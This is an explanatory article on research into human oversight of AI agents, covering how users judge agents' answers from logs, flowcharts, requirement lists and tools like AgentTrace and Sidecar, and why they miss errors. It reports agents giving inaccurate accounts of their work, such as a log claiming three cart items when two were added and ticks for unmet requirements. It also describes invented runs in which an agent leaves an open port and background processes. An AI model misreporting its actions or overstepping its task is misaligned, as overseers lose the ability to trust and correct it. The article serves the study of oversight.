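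The pizza task went much better, with one wrong attempt in nine. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser had only two. The participant read and believed the log. Reading it more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error, and the participant would have had to compare it with the cart.

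Some people noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of six matching recipes and decided that five were probably enough. Accepting five is reasonable for someone who wants dinner ideas, so an incomplete result doesn't always mean that oversight has failed.

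### Flowchart, citations and requirements

Participants found the log long and repetitive. The second study therefore tried three shorter displays of finished runs, with the full log still available beside them:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
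- The specification display listed the task's requirements, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

The researchers made these displays by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Each participant reviewed three answers with each display, two wrong and one right.

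| Display | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements did best, but each display had its own set of tasks, and the list's set may have been easier. Participants also spent longer with the list and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. This extra checking may explain some of the list's advantage.

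### Why a reasonable process persuades

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. They were judging the agent's plan, which can be sound even when the answer is wrong. For the aquarium task, a good plan is to look up both prices, multiply the day tickets by four and subtract. The plan looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on the website or guessed it, and a flowchart of the run could too.

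A reasonable process is strong evidence for an answer only if wrong answers usually lack one. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Among answers with a reasonable process, the share that are right is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The process shown in the log raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50% to 53%, so a reader who treats it as near proof will be far too confident.

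Screenshots can mislead in a similar way because they don't show what the agent missed. In the recipe task, most wrong results arose because the agent didn't scroll through the appetiser section. A reader could confirm every recipe on the agent's list without learning that others existed. Participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it pointed to choices the agent could have made differently. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found.

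### How long and short records both hide errors

Important lines are easy to miss in a full log. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded runs of web tasks and marked the steps a reader would need to trace or check the answer. The average run had about twelve steps, of which three were needed. The others included page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Systems with several agents can produce much longer logs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes one in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

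A summary is quicker to read than the full log, but it can leave out the faulty step. If it shortens "youth price not found, using an estimate" to "compared ticket prices", the reader can't tell that the agent estimated a price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore kept the full log in their third study and added a guide to it.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, from an agent that used GPT-5. For four answers they had the original log and screenshots. For the other four they had a new interface, which added a list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant lines and images. They could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

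| Measure | Original log | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the confidence ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 would mean that the average rating for the new interface was higher than about 80% of the ratings for the original.

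The gain in accuracy was two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the original log and the new interface, so the new interface didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that participants no longer rejected.

The new interface also made participants' confidence less informative. Among those who accepted an answer, average confidence with the original log was 5.05 when the answer was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so lower confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 when the answer was right and 4.82 when it was wrong. The green ticks may have contributed, since the researchers again ticked any requirement that the agent reported meeting.

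These estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their interface reopens the web pages behind an answer with the agent's filters and searches applied, so the user can check and correct them. Fourteen participants recruited at a university reached correct answers in 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary display with source links. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 17 of 28 with the ordinary display, a difference that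 could easily be due to chance.

People also miss errors in code that an agent writes, and they are often confident when they do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which some of the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden fault. Participants fixed 28 of 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

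In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, but many of their checks couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Practice may help. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, they fixed 18 of 35 hidden faults, up from 10 of 36, although their confidence hardly changed.

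### AgentTrace and the question of what the agent did

In *What Did It Actually Do?* (March 2026), Peng and Li reported more favourable results for a prototype called AgentTrace. They first interviewed 16 people, who were often unsure what an agent might have changed on their computer or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. AgentTrace addresses these questions with five views: a timeline, the files and other resources the agent touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each action, and the changes that remain afterwards.

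Twelve other people reviewed three invented runs, both with AgentTrace and with a chat-style summary plus a simplified log. Each run included risky actions. In one, the agent completed its task but also opened a network port and left behind a background process or scheduled task.

| Measure | Summary and simplified log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
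| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

All three improvements were statistically significant. They don't conflict with the Magentic-UI results, because the two studies measured different things. Peng and Li asked what the agent had done, and readers could find the answer in their display, which listed lasting changes such as the open port. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the agent's answer was right, which a record of its actions may not show. To catch a wrong youth price, for example, the reader has to find the correct one.

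AgentTrace was a mock-up with invented runs, so its entries didn't depend on software detecting every change correctly. A working product might get some changes wrong. In the pizza case, its list of lasting changes would show two items if the software read the cart, but three if it copied the agent's log. The simplified log may also have contained fewer facts than AgentTrace's five views, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra information rather than the presentation.

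Peng and Li conclude that the prototype led to better-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how safe the agent's behaviour really was, but they relied on participants' ratings of themselves. Average confidence in judging safety rose from 3.1 to 5.4 out of 7, but the paper doesn't report whether it also rose among people who had missed a risk. The Magentic-UI study made that comparison and found that confidence rose even among people who had missed a problem.

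### Watching the agent while it works

A user who spots a mistake during a run can stop the agent before it submits an order. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) describes interviews with twelve people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its steps unreadable. "I don't know what it's doing," one said. Those who turned to other work or their phones often lost track of the task.

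Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat that reads the agent's progress and lists decisions the user never specified. Sixteen people used agents to make web prototypes or videos, with and without it. With Sidecar, the share of waiting time they spent on other browser tabs fell from 35% to 13%, and six people noticed unwanted decisions during a run. The typical rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The study didn't count errors in the finished work, so it can't show whether participants caught more of them overall.

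More chances to intervene may not be enough to help users correct an agent's mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. Users can reduce the need for monitoring by setting limits or agreeing on a plan before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who did both and also monitored the agents and reviewed the agents' work afterwards.

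### Whether users should carry the burden

Writing for the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without making it practical for users to oversee them. To step in at the right moment, a user has to understand the agent's limits, see what it is doing and be able to control it. Passi and Singh say developers have concentrated on pause buttons and approval requests because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

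They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They want developers to let users click on part of an answer and see the steps that led to it. They also say that organisations using agents should secure access to the logs and give reviewers enough time, training and authority to stop a run.

Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing agents on data analysis. In one test, an agent had to calculate each fruit fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the group. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, but its final number happened to fall within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. This was the reverse of the aquarium case, because the process was wrong and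 the answer looked right. Reading the record did help these researchers, who knew how the analysis should be done.

Studies from one laboratory can't show how often users of web agents face this problem, or whether the proposed changes would help people catch more errors. The Magentic-UI studies support the view that having a person review a log isn't enough to catch errors, but their two tests of new displays used questions whose answers participants could look up again. The results may not apply to bookings, which a user can't safely repeat.

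Developers and employers can't do all the checking for the user, either. They don't know whether the family lives in Washington State or whether five recipes are enough, so the user still has to check those details or give them to the agent in advance.
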